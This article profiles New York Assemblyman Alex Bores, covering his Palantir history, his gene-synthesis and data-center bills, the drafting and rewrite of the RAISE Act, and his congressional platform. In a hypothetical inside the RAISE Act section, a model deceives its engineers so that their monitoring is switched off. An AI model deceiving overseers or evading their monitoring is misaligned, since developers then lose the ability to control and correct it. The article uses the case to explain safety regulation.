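# Alex Bores: AI legislation in New York and the 2026 campaign for Congress

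## Career at Palantir and technology bills in the New York Assembly

Alex Bores is a Democratic politician and computer scientist who has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, since January 2023. He became known outside his district first as the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models, and then as a candidate for Congress. AI-linked political groups spent more than $20 million on that race, some to elect Bores and some to defeat him. On June 23, 2026, he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about four percentage points.

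The field also included a grandson of John F. Kennedy and a former Republican lawyer famous for attacking Donald Trump. But four days before the vote, Nichols (2026) wrote in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* that the fight over Bores and AI had drawn more attention than anything else in the contest.

### Frontier models, New York bills and the NY-12 primary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. "Capable" is too vague for companies to know whether a law applies to them, so these laws define frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. They can also use training cost. The version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 used a training cost above $100 million as one of its tests, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025).

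An Assembly member and a senator usually introduce separate copies of a New York bill, with numbers that start with A and S respectively. Both houses must pass identical text. The legislature then decides when to send the bill to the governor, and it can wait for months. In 2026 the two houses adjourned on June 5 after passing 759 bills, by the count in NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026). At least one of the most contested bills had still not reached Governor Kathy Hochul at the start of December. Once a bill arrives, the governor has up to 30 days to sign it, veto it or negotiate its wording, according to *AISN 57* (2025), a newsletter the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published while the RAISE Act was pending.

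The bargaining produces a chapter amendment. The governor signs the bill as it stands, and in exchange legislators agree to pass a second law the following year that changes the first. A bill can therefore become law before legislators have voted on its final content. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reported that in November 2026 Hochul signed 40 of a batch of 61 bills, with chapter amendments for at least five of them, and vetoed the other 21. One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users about possible inaccuracies. The legislature works in two-year cycles, and bills that have not passed both houses by the end of the second year have to start over. The current cycle closes at the end of 2026.

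The money in Bores's congressional race came largely through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, so long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Its spending for or against a candidate counts as an independent expenditure, which it must report to the Federal Election Commission. A handful of donors can use a super PAC to buy more advertising than the candidates can afford.

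The seat is New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), which Jerry Nadler is leaving. The Manhattan district votes so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary normally wins the general election. The primary is in June, and only registered Democrats can vote in it.

### From Cornell to the Assembly

Bores grew up on the Upper East Side and handled constituents' problems for a member of the City Council in 2008 and 2009. He studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell University, where he won a seat on the board of trustees. He later took a master's degree in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology, specialising in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data.

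After about a year at the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, Bores joined Palantir in November 2014. Palantir sells software for combining and searching large collections of data, and government agencies are among its main customers. He started as a data scientist. By the time he left in March 2019, he was one of a few people leading the company's federal government work, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). He worked on investigations of pharmacies and opioid overprescribing for the Justice Department. He also worked on projects for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

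After Palantir, Bores worked at two smaller technology firms. He ran the commercial division and served as acting general manager at Merlon, an AI company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks and has since gone out of business. From 2020 to 2022 he held senior posts at Promise. He entered the race for the open Assembly seat in the 73rd district in March 2022 and won it that November.

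### Why Bores left Palantir

Bores says he quit Palantir over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. His reason for leaving matters because he ran for Congress as a supporter of abolishing ICE and as a technologist willing to confront technology companies. His departure supports both claims if his account is true, but otherwise his five years at the company count against him.

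In 2022 Bores told interviewers that he had never worked on the ICE contract, had objected to it inside the company, and had quit "when they made the decision to renew" without the safeguards he was recommending. Alyssa Cass, the spokesperson for his congressional campaign, gave City & State a fuller account in January 2026. She said that Palantir had helped the ICE division that investigates drug and human trafficking during the Obama administration, and that Bores planned to leave when it became clear that the company would also let the deportation division use its software. Cass added that he gave up an offer of stock options, declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and had earlier refused a government request to bring immigration work into a Justice Department contract.

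ICE was already a Palantir customer when Bores joined the company in 2014. In 2017 The Intercept reported that ICE's deportation division had access to the case management system Palantir had built. People inside and outside the company called for it to drop the contract well before Bores left in March 2019, with a job at Merlon already arranged. ICE renewed the contract five months later, in August 2019. His 2022 wording is therefore accurate only if "the decision to renew" means an intention he could see forming inside the company rather than the renewal itself. Cass said much the same, that he had thought the renewal likely in advance. The only internal objections Bores described to City & State were conversations with colleagues.

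In February, a second report, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026), noted that Bores's ICE explanation for leaving Palantir was a key part of his campaign message. Bloomberg reported conflicting accounts of his departure, and Bores disputed that reporting. The claim in the headline is an allegation unrelated to Palantir's work for ICE, and it is relevant to the public story only as part of a competing account of his departure.

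Bores is known to have left before the renewal and after two years of public controversy about the contract, which fits his explanation. But the support for it comes mainly from statements he and his campaign made after he entered politics. That he had a new job lined up is weak evidence either way, since people who leave on principle also need to earn a living. Objections to the ICE work were probably one reason he left, but outsiders cannot tell how much they mattered.

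Another critic, Kirsten John Foy, who heads the civil rights nonprofit Arc of Justice, argued that New York could not oppose ICE while sending people to Washington whose careers were embedded in "the very machinery that sustains it." Cass replied that Bores wanted to abolish ICE and was already working against mass deportation. Palantir employees also donated to his campaign. Bores said they gave $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on the first day, not counting former employees, who he said were harder to search for.

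### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Bores's technology bills in the Assembly have extended well beyond AI. The most technical of them concerns gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. A laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Biologists depend on the service, but a customer could also use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin, so many providers check their orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traced how this screening began as a voluntary industry practice and has moved toward government requirements, with support from both parties and the industry. Under a voluntary system, a buyer whom one company turns away can try another that does not screen orders.

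Bores is the lead sponsor of the Bioterrorism Prevention Act in the Assembly. An earlier version dates from the 2023–24 session, and he introduced the current one in January 2025. The current text (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A3283*, 2025) would have required gene synthesis companies in the state to follow the protocols of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and would have written the minimum steps into law.

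When an order comes in, the company first compares the complete sequence with a database of regulated pathogens, drawn from official lists such as the federal register of "select agents" and the Australia Group's export control list. It then compares the sequence with at least one large public reference collection, such as GenBank. The second search helps because dangerous organisms share a good deal of DNA with harmless relatives. If a stretch of sequence matches a common soil bacterium as well as it matches a pathogen, it is little evidence of the buyer's purpose. Even a true match doesn't prove bad intent, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need pathogen DNA, so someone still has to find out who the customer is.

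The Senate companion, which Michael Gianaris introduced in February 2026, drops the technical steps and instead requires companies to follow rules that the state Department of Health will write. Its first version did not specify what the rules should contain. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9279A* (2026), requires them to cover identifying potentially dangerous sequences, screening potential customers, and keeping records of the genes a company makes or delivers. The department must use generally accepted industry standards and consider the consortium's recommendations.

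There is a good argument for this change, because screening methods age quickly and a department can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Hopkins lists keeping rules adaptable among the main difficulties in this field. But she also warns of regulatory capture, where regulated companies come to shape the rules, and the bill runs some of that risk by having the department start from industry standards. The amended text also sets no deadline for the rules and no penalty of its own. It would take effect 90 days after becoming law, but a company's duties would remain vague until the department acted. The 2025 version applied to providers "in the state". The 2026 Senate version omits those words, so it might also reach companies elsewhere that ship to New York, though it is unclear how far the state could enforce that.

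PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* records that the Assembly passed the bill on March 23, 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The Senate copy had reached the floor calendar by May, and end-of-session press coverage listed the bill among those passed by both houses. It is unclear whether Hochul has since acted on it.

### Synthetic media and training data

Two other Bores proposals deal with generative AI. One would require companies to attach provenance data to what their systems produce, to help people tell real recordings from synthetic ones. This data is a record that travels with the file and shows that an AI system made or altered it. It helps most with honest users and careful platforms, because someone who wants to deceive can often remove the record or take a screenshot. The other bill would require developers to disclose information about their training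 data, which writers, artists and outside researchers otherwise have little way to learn about.

Neither bill passed the legislature in 2025. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* reports that several AI bills came close that June, but only the RAISE Act passed both houses. The two bills' progress in 2026 is less clear.

### The data center moratorium

Bores had a smaller part, as a co-sponsor, in the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642 in the Senate, A11560 in the Assembly), the bill that has attracted the most public argument. It would stop the state for one year from issuing certain permits for large new data centers. These centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, use enormous amounts of electricity and often need a steady supply of water for cooling. Residents near proposed sites worry about their bills and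 the strain on the power grid. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, led the effort in the Senate.

The pause would cover facilities of 20 megawatts or more. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* notes exemptions, including one for projects already under construction. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists the bill's lasting provisions as environmental impact assessments, separate rate classes for electricity and water, and labor protections. On June 4, 2026, the Senate passed the bill 44 to 16 and the Assembly passed it 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

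Instead of signing the bill, Hochul issued an executive order on July 14 that pauses new "hyperscale" data centers for up to a year while the state works out how to assess their effects. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country. According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), the governor's staff said she chose an order because it was the quickest route, and that talks with the legislature over the bill would continue.

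The order and the bill each impose a one-year pause, but the order covers fewer projects. It applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The bill would also pause a 30-megawatt site, which can go ahead under the order. A governor can withdraw an executive order alone, while repealing a statute requires votes in both houses of the legislature.

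Because of that difference, supporters kept pressing for the bill after July. Gonzalez spoke at a rally for it on December 2, when it had not yet reached the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). If the legislature delivers it at the end of December, Hochul's 30 days will run into late January 2027.

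## Writing and negotiating the RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026

The RAISE Act went through the same kind of bargaining with Hochul a year before the data center bill, and the final law differed from the original bill. Bores introduced it in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic senator from Brooklyn, introduced the Senate version on March 27. Hochul signed it on December 19 on the condition that legislators replace its text. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies that train frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The sponsors had also wanted to forbid the release of dangerous models, but the final law leaves out that ban.

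### What the sponsors wanted, and what they gave up before passage

The New York State Senate's first text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to write and publish a safety plan and keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm."

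Two other provisions would have helped outsiders see whether the company was complying. Every year, the company would have had to hire an independent auditor, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The bill would also have barred it from punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers for warning the attorney general of a serious risk, even if the company was obeying the law at the time.

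The sponsors dropped both provisions before the vote, and the New York State Senate text that passed in June contains no audit requirement or section on employees. Without an auditor, the attorney general would have had to rely mainly on the companies' own documents and test records.

The sponsors also changed the maximum fines. In March the maximum was 5% of the developer's total spending on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. In June it became $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The two formulas give the same result for a developer that has spent $200 million. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million.

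Another amendment narrowed a developer's responsibility for what other people do with its model. At first, the developer was responsible if it had made a harm "substantially easier or more likely." By June, its activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

The bill kept its ban on unreasonably risky deployment and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents through all of this. Gounardes had gathered 12 Senate co-sponsors, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The Assembly co-sponsors included Micah Lasher, who later defeated Bores in the race for Congress. Both houses passed the bill in June with support from both parties.

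### Hochul's rewrite

Technology companies lobbied against the bill for the rest of the year. Hochul had until the end of December to sign it, or it would not become law, and she took nearly all of that time.

Meanwhile, on September 29, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), which relies mainly on disclosure and does not ban the release of dangerous models. Hochul then proposed replacing almost the whole New York bill with California's text. Bores and Gounardes objected to how much they would lose. They eventually accepted the California law as the base and got several additions, including their 72-hour deadline and a state office to run the law.

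In a memorandum issued with her signature, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Bores nevertheless called the signing "a major victory in what will soon be a national fight," in a statement reprinted in *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law.

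The Senate passed the chapter amendment 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026, and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to PolicyRisk. The June text that Hochul signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, on March 19, so it seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendment replaced it and moved the start date to 2027.

### The two texts compared

The amendment repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with a new one. The table compares the text that passed in June 2025 with the final law, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026).

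| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | Anyone who trains a frontier model; the heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Severe harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
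| Releasing a dangerous model | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Not barred |
| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework, which the company must follow |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general and the state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues for fines |
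| Outside audits | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None |

Both versions start from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The June text added a cost test and also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The final law has no separate rule for distilled models.

Measuring size by revenue instead of training costs helps young companies. The June text would have imposed every duty on a start-up that had spent $1 billion on training but had little revenue yet. The final law requires such a company to publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but not to have a safety framework. The attorney general can fine only large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face those fines if it failed to report.

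The final law defines severe harm more broadly than the June version in two ways. It lowers the number of victims required, and it adds a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" to the list of dangers. The June list included only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement. The final law excludes information that is already publicly available in similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

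A large frontier developer's framework must describe in detail how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also describe how it manages risks from models it uses only internally, and send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. When it releases a model, it must summarize the results of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It could report that they were not involved at all, so this requirement is much weaker than the audit in the first bill.

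Legal summaries of the RAISE Act disagree about whether it protects whistleblowers. Only the March 2025 text did. The final law has neither whistleblower protection nor third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly states. Employees can still rely on New York's general labor law, which protects workers who report violations of law or substantial dangers to public safety.

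### What a company must do after an incident

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers at a large frontier developer find that a model has been deceiving them to switch off their monitoring. The deception happened during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke it, and it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Under the June text, the company would have had until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the attorney general and the homeland security division. The notice would have had to give the date of the event, explain why it qualified as a safety incident, and describe it in plain language. Missing the deadline could have cost the company $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and the attorney general could also have sought an injunction. If the event showed that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the company would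 have had to stop offering it to customers.

Under the final law the deadline is also Thursday at 9 a.m., but the report goes to the new office and must also state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning. The penalty for a missed report is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. $1 million is less than one day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. No rule requires the company to withdraw the model unless its own framework commits it to do so.

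Suppose instead that thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody is hurt. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The June text required a report if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a large concession, and it is easy to miss because the reporting deadline stayed the same. The final law requires far fewer reports before anyone is hurt, which is when they are most useful.

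### The case against the bill, and Bores's replies

Opponents had a serious objection to the deployment ban because there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model's risk is "unreasonable," and the bill did not supply one. A company could test a model carefully, release it in good faith, and learn only when sued that the attorney general considered its risk unreasonable. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that this gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion and left the legislature little say as safety standards developed. A cautious company might therefore hold back useful models.

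Bores replied that the bill mostly wrote into law promises the companies had already made. The leading developers had published voluntary safety policies, and the bill let each company write its own plan. His reply is good on the safety plans but weaker on the ban. Courts often apply standards of reasonableness, in cases about cars and medicines for example, but they have decades of earlier judgments to guide them, and there were none for frontier models. Hochul's complaint about specificity was similar to the opponents'.

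After the June vote, TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that opponents also warned that state laws would fragment national policy. Developers generally release one model nationwide, so if states set conflicting rules, a company has to meet the strictest of them everywhere, and New York's legislators end up governing people in Texas who didn't elect them.

Bores has said that he would welcome a strong federal standard, but that states should not have to wait for Congress to pass one. The compromise with Hochul helped his case because New York and California now use the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and a company that complies in California has already done most of what New York requires.

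The third objection concerned research and open models, whose weights anyone can download. The June text required large developers to test whether their models could be modified in dangerous ways and to take appropriate precautions. A developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards with further training, so the only adequate precaution for a sufficiently capable model might have been to keep the weights private. That would have hurt researchers who depend on open models and cannot afford to train their own.

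Bores answered that the bill applied only to the largest developers. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and no small laboratory spends $100 million on training. He was right about who had to comply, but the objection also concerned people who use the models that large companies give away. The final law largely removes this problem because it doesn't ban deployment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's signing memorandum addressed a remaining difficulty by allowing the original developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report if an unaffiliated outsider has modified the model. The amended statute has no such provision, though the new office could adopt one by regulation.

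### Whether Hochul gutted the bill

Critics on the other side said, with good reason, that the final law had lost the parts that mattered. The maximum fines fell by 90%, the attorney general lost the express power to seek injunctions under the act, and developers no longer have to report many near misses.

Removing the deployment ban changed the law more than any of these. Each large frontier developer now sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses how to respond to them. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its plan or lying about it. But a developer with a weak plan could follow it and release a model that most experts consider dangerous without violating the act.

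Bores maintains that the law still raised the minimum standard. It did so compared with voluntary policies, which a company can abandon whenever they become inconvenient. A large frontier developer must now have a plan and follow it. If it materially weakens the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and competitors and journalists can read both. However, California had already imposed most of these duties, so New York's contribution is what Bores and Gounardes added to the California text.

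New York's clearest addition to California's rules is a shorter reporting deadline. California allows 15 days for most incidents, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, which is five times as long as New York allows. Both states set a 24-hour limit when lives are in imminent danger. New York's maximum fine also rises to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's stays at $1 million.

New York also demands somewhat more from the safety plans. California asks how a developer "approaches" the listed risks, while New York asks for a detailed account of how the developer "handles" them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the two laws' wording on this point as the same. The difference is small and will probably matter only if New York's officials reject a vague plan that California would have accepted.

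The new office could prove to be the most important gain. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying a share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The office can also write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, such as requiring information on what happened after an incident. It could therefore recover some of what the sponsors conceded on disclosure without another vote in the legislature. Restoring the deployment ban by regulation would be much harder to justify, since this power concerns reporting and publication.

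California is stricter on one point that the New York sponsors had cared about at the start. Its law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers.

### Preparations and federal opposition in December 2026

The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul proposed it in January 2026, and Tech:NYC (2026), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the idea. On September 21, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company. Bores and Gounardes joined her at the news conference. Spangler (2026) reported that Hochul also said the state might look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch," which the RAISE Act does not require.

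DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers have until January 1 to register. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Cristy Phillips leads the unit, which was still hiring staff in mid-November. James had already invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that her office helped draft the act. Anonymity gives workers some protection, but less if their employer can guess who made the report.

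These steps are mostly administrative. The main duties are in the statute and begin on January 1 whether or not DIGIT has written detailed regulations. Until the office gives guidance, companies will have to judge how much detail a framework needs. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may learn little before DIGIT's first annual report, due in 2028. DIGIT may share the reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed sending them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

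The federal government could still interfere with the act. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed it, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with laws the administration considers onerous. The department set up a task force in January to bring the challenges. In September a White House official repeated to Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation."

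An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. Preemption requires a valid federal rule that overrides the state's, and Congress has not passed a statute that displaces the RAISE Act. In court, opponents could argue that the act unconstitutionally compels speech by making companies publish their safety plans, or that it burdens interstate commerce. Its drafters prepared for some of these challenges by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and by keeping the rest of the act in force if a judge strikes down one section. DIGIT can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. If the federal government adopted one, companies could follow a single set of reporting rules, but they would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

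## Statements on AI risk and proposals for federal law

Bores hoped to pass a stronger, national version of the RAISE Act in Congress, after compromising on the state law in Albany. When he first argued for the act, he talked mostly about weapons and automated crime. By the June 2026 primary, he was talking more about jobs and about who would control AI and its profits.

### The dangers and benefits Bores describes

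Bores described the risks of AI in detail in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around May 2025, when the bill was before the legislature. He said most of his colleagues were working on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He aimed the RAISE Act at dangers that had barely begun to appear, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and automated crime. He also thought more of the risk was coming from models that companies use internally.

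Bores expects AI's benefits to come from the same abilities as its risks. In November 2025, he said he was "very bullish" on AI and warned that the pathways that might let it cure diseases might also let it build a bioweapon (Newsio, 2025). A month later, he compared AI to nuclear energy in Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (2025). His mother has multiple sclerosis, and he has said he is excited about what AI could do for autoimmune diseases. His nearer-term hopes include personal tutoring and shorter waits on government phone lines, where he once spent four hours.

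On May 7, 2026, an interviewer in The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* asked Bores how likely AI was to cause an apocalypse. He called the chance "high enough that it should be a real concern of the federal government" and declined to give a number. He then said that the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%, which he thought was reasonable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, however, the median was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and the questions covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

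Bores argued that the government should act on any risk of extinction measured in whole percentage points, whatever the exact number. This is a good reason for Congress to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't show which law would help. Requiring companies to publish safety plans might reduce a 10% risk by very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote a book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Bores found the book interesting but disagreed with "the exact calculations".

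Bores was worried about jobs before his campaign began. In the 2025 podcast, he questioned the common view that new technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. In the past, a worker who retrained could expect the new skill to last for the rest of a career. If AI learns new skills faster than people can, it may take over the next job before the worker has finished training for it. Bores said that nobody really had a policy answer, and that he wanted to work on one once the RAISE Act was through.

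A week before the primary, Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), an article for The Nation, that "tens of millions of workers face displacement." He compared AI with industrialization and electrification, and asked whether the gains would spread widely or go to a few people. The article mentions children's brains and the environment in passing, but does not mention bioweapons or extinction. He had endorsed the 10% figure only five weeks earlier, so his emphasis to voters had probably changed more than his beliefs. In 2025, he had said that AI would not rank near the top of his constituents' concerns, and that when they raised it he heard a lot about jobs and privacy.

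### Why he wants to replace voluntary commitments

Bores doesn't think most AI developers are acting in bad faith. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "these labs are not the enemy" and that he had accepted about 90% of the changes companies suggested to the bill. He worries that competition could lead a company to skip a safety test it had promised to run, for example if it had fallen two months behind its rivals and quarterly results were due. A law would hold the company to the plan it wrote when it was under less pressure.

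He compared this to cigarette companies that knew their products caused cancer and denied it, and to oil companies that did the same about climate change. The comparison fits a developer that finds a danger and hides it, but it fits less well if the developer never looked hard enough to find one. Test results for frontier models are also often open to honest disagreement. This is a reason for someone outside the company to do the testing.

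### The platform of February 12, 2026

Bores published a federal AI platform with eight parts and 43 points. He warned that AI was improving so fast that much of the platform might need rewriting by the time Congress could act, according to *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, an NBC News story copied on NBC News Clone. Several parts extend bills he had worked on in New York, and others would have Congress do what the state had not managed to do.

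**Children's safety.** AI services would have to verify users' ages, get parents' consent, let parents see their children's conversations, and scan for signs of self-harm. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* also lists guidelines for AI education and a ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. New York already has rules on chatbots and self-harm. Bores had also worked on state legislation against such material, which would have protected companies from liability when they test whether their own systems can produce it.

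This part of Bores's platform is closest to the Trump administration's position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), published five weeks later, also asks Congress for parental controls, age checks, and features that reduce self-harm and sexual exploitation. For the age checks, it would accept a parent's statement of the child's age. Stricter checks are harder to evade but may require adults to hand over identity documents too, which is in tension with the next part of the platform.

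**Data privacy.** Bores proposes a national privacy law that would give people rights over their data and ban its sale. *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), a blogger's summary of his platform, says companies would also have to disclose what data they collect, what they train their models on, and when a customer is dealing with an AI system. The training-data rule extends Bores's New York bill. The other proposals had no comprehensive state privacy law to build on, because New York had worked on one for years without passing it. Congress has been trying to pass a national one for more than a decade.

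**Deepfakes.** Bores's platform includes standards that would let viewers trace the origin and editing history of an image, video or recording, along with penalties for malicious deepfakes. This extends his provenance bill, which promoted an industry standard called C2PA. In the Odd Lots interview, he proposed countering people who strip out provenance data by making it so common that viewers expect it on every file. Videos without it would then look suspicious, including many genuine recordings from older cameras.

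**Data centers.** Under Bores's platform, developers would pay for the grid upgrades they need, residents' electricity rates would not rise to cover them, and centers that use green energy would get faster approval. In May 2026, Bores said a company would move to the front of the queue for permits and connections if it ran on a very high share of renewable power, paid for its own connection and paid extra to improve the wider grid. He has not said what share of renewable power would qualify. He wants Congress to set these terms because companies can play one state off against another. The New York moratorium he co-sponsored would instead stop new permits for a year.

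Under Bores's platform, large companies would have to report job changes caused by AI, and could not let an AI system alone decide whom to hire or fire. For a transitional period, AI would need the same licences as a human doing the same work. As an example, Bores suggested in May that driverless taxis might still need a medallion, the permit New York taxi owners buy, for a generation. That would protect drivers who put their savings into medallions, but passengers would wait longer for any fall in fares. The platform also includes funding for retraining, although Bores has doubts about whether retraining can keep up.

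Bores describes the frontier-model section of his platform as a national RAISE Act, but it goes beyond the law Hochul signed. It would require independent safety testing, which is closer to the outside audits in his first bill than to anything in the final law. It would also require companies to report cybersecurity incidents, and create ways to hold them accountable when an AI system causes "demonstrable harm." Summaries of the platform do not mention the deployment ban that the sponsors lost in Albany. Asked about the New York law in May, Bores said it was the strongest AI safety law in the country and added, "I'm embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country."

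The last two parts concern the government itself. Bores would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and have large developers confidentially tell regulators what their models can do. He also wants officials to rehearse for different AI futures, including one in which progress slows, as the Defense Department rehearses for wars. To keep the country competitive, he proposes export controls, work with allies on safety standards, and money for academic research.

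### How the AI dividend would work

The platform mentioned an "AI dividend" in one line, and Bores published a fuller plan on April 20, 2026. The dividend would start only if AI did serious damage to employment, unlike a universal basic income, which would pay everyone regardless of the state of the economy. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

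In *AI Is Moving Fast*, an article about the plan, Bores lists three possible triggers for the payments: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling or squeezed wages in affected industries, and a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. Payments would begin automatically once the figures crossed a threshold, so that politicians could not delay them.

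The first source of money would be a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies usually pay for by the million. The tax would raise more as businesses used more AI. The second source would be warrants in frontier AI companies, which would give the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price far above today's. Bores gives no prices, but if a share cost $100 today and the warrant set a price of $400, the government would gain from using the warrant only once the share rose above $400. If the share reached $1,000, the government could buy it at $400 and make $600.

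The third source is the tax code. Companies can write off what they spend on AI, but they pay payroll taxes when they hire people. Bores would reduce the write-off when an investment "leads to less work" and make hiring cheaper. The revenue from all these sources would go to direct payments to Americans, to education and help for workers changing jobs, and to public oversight of AI.

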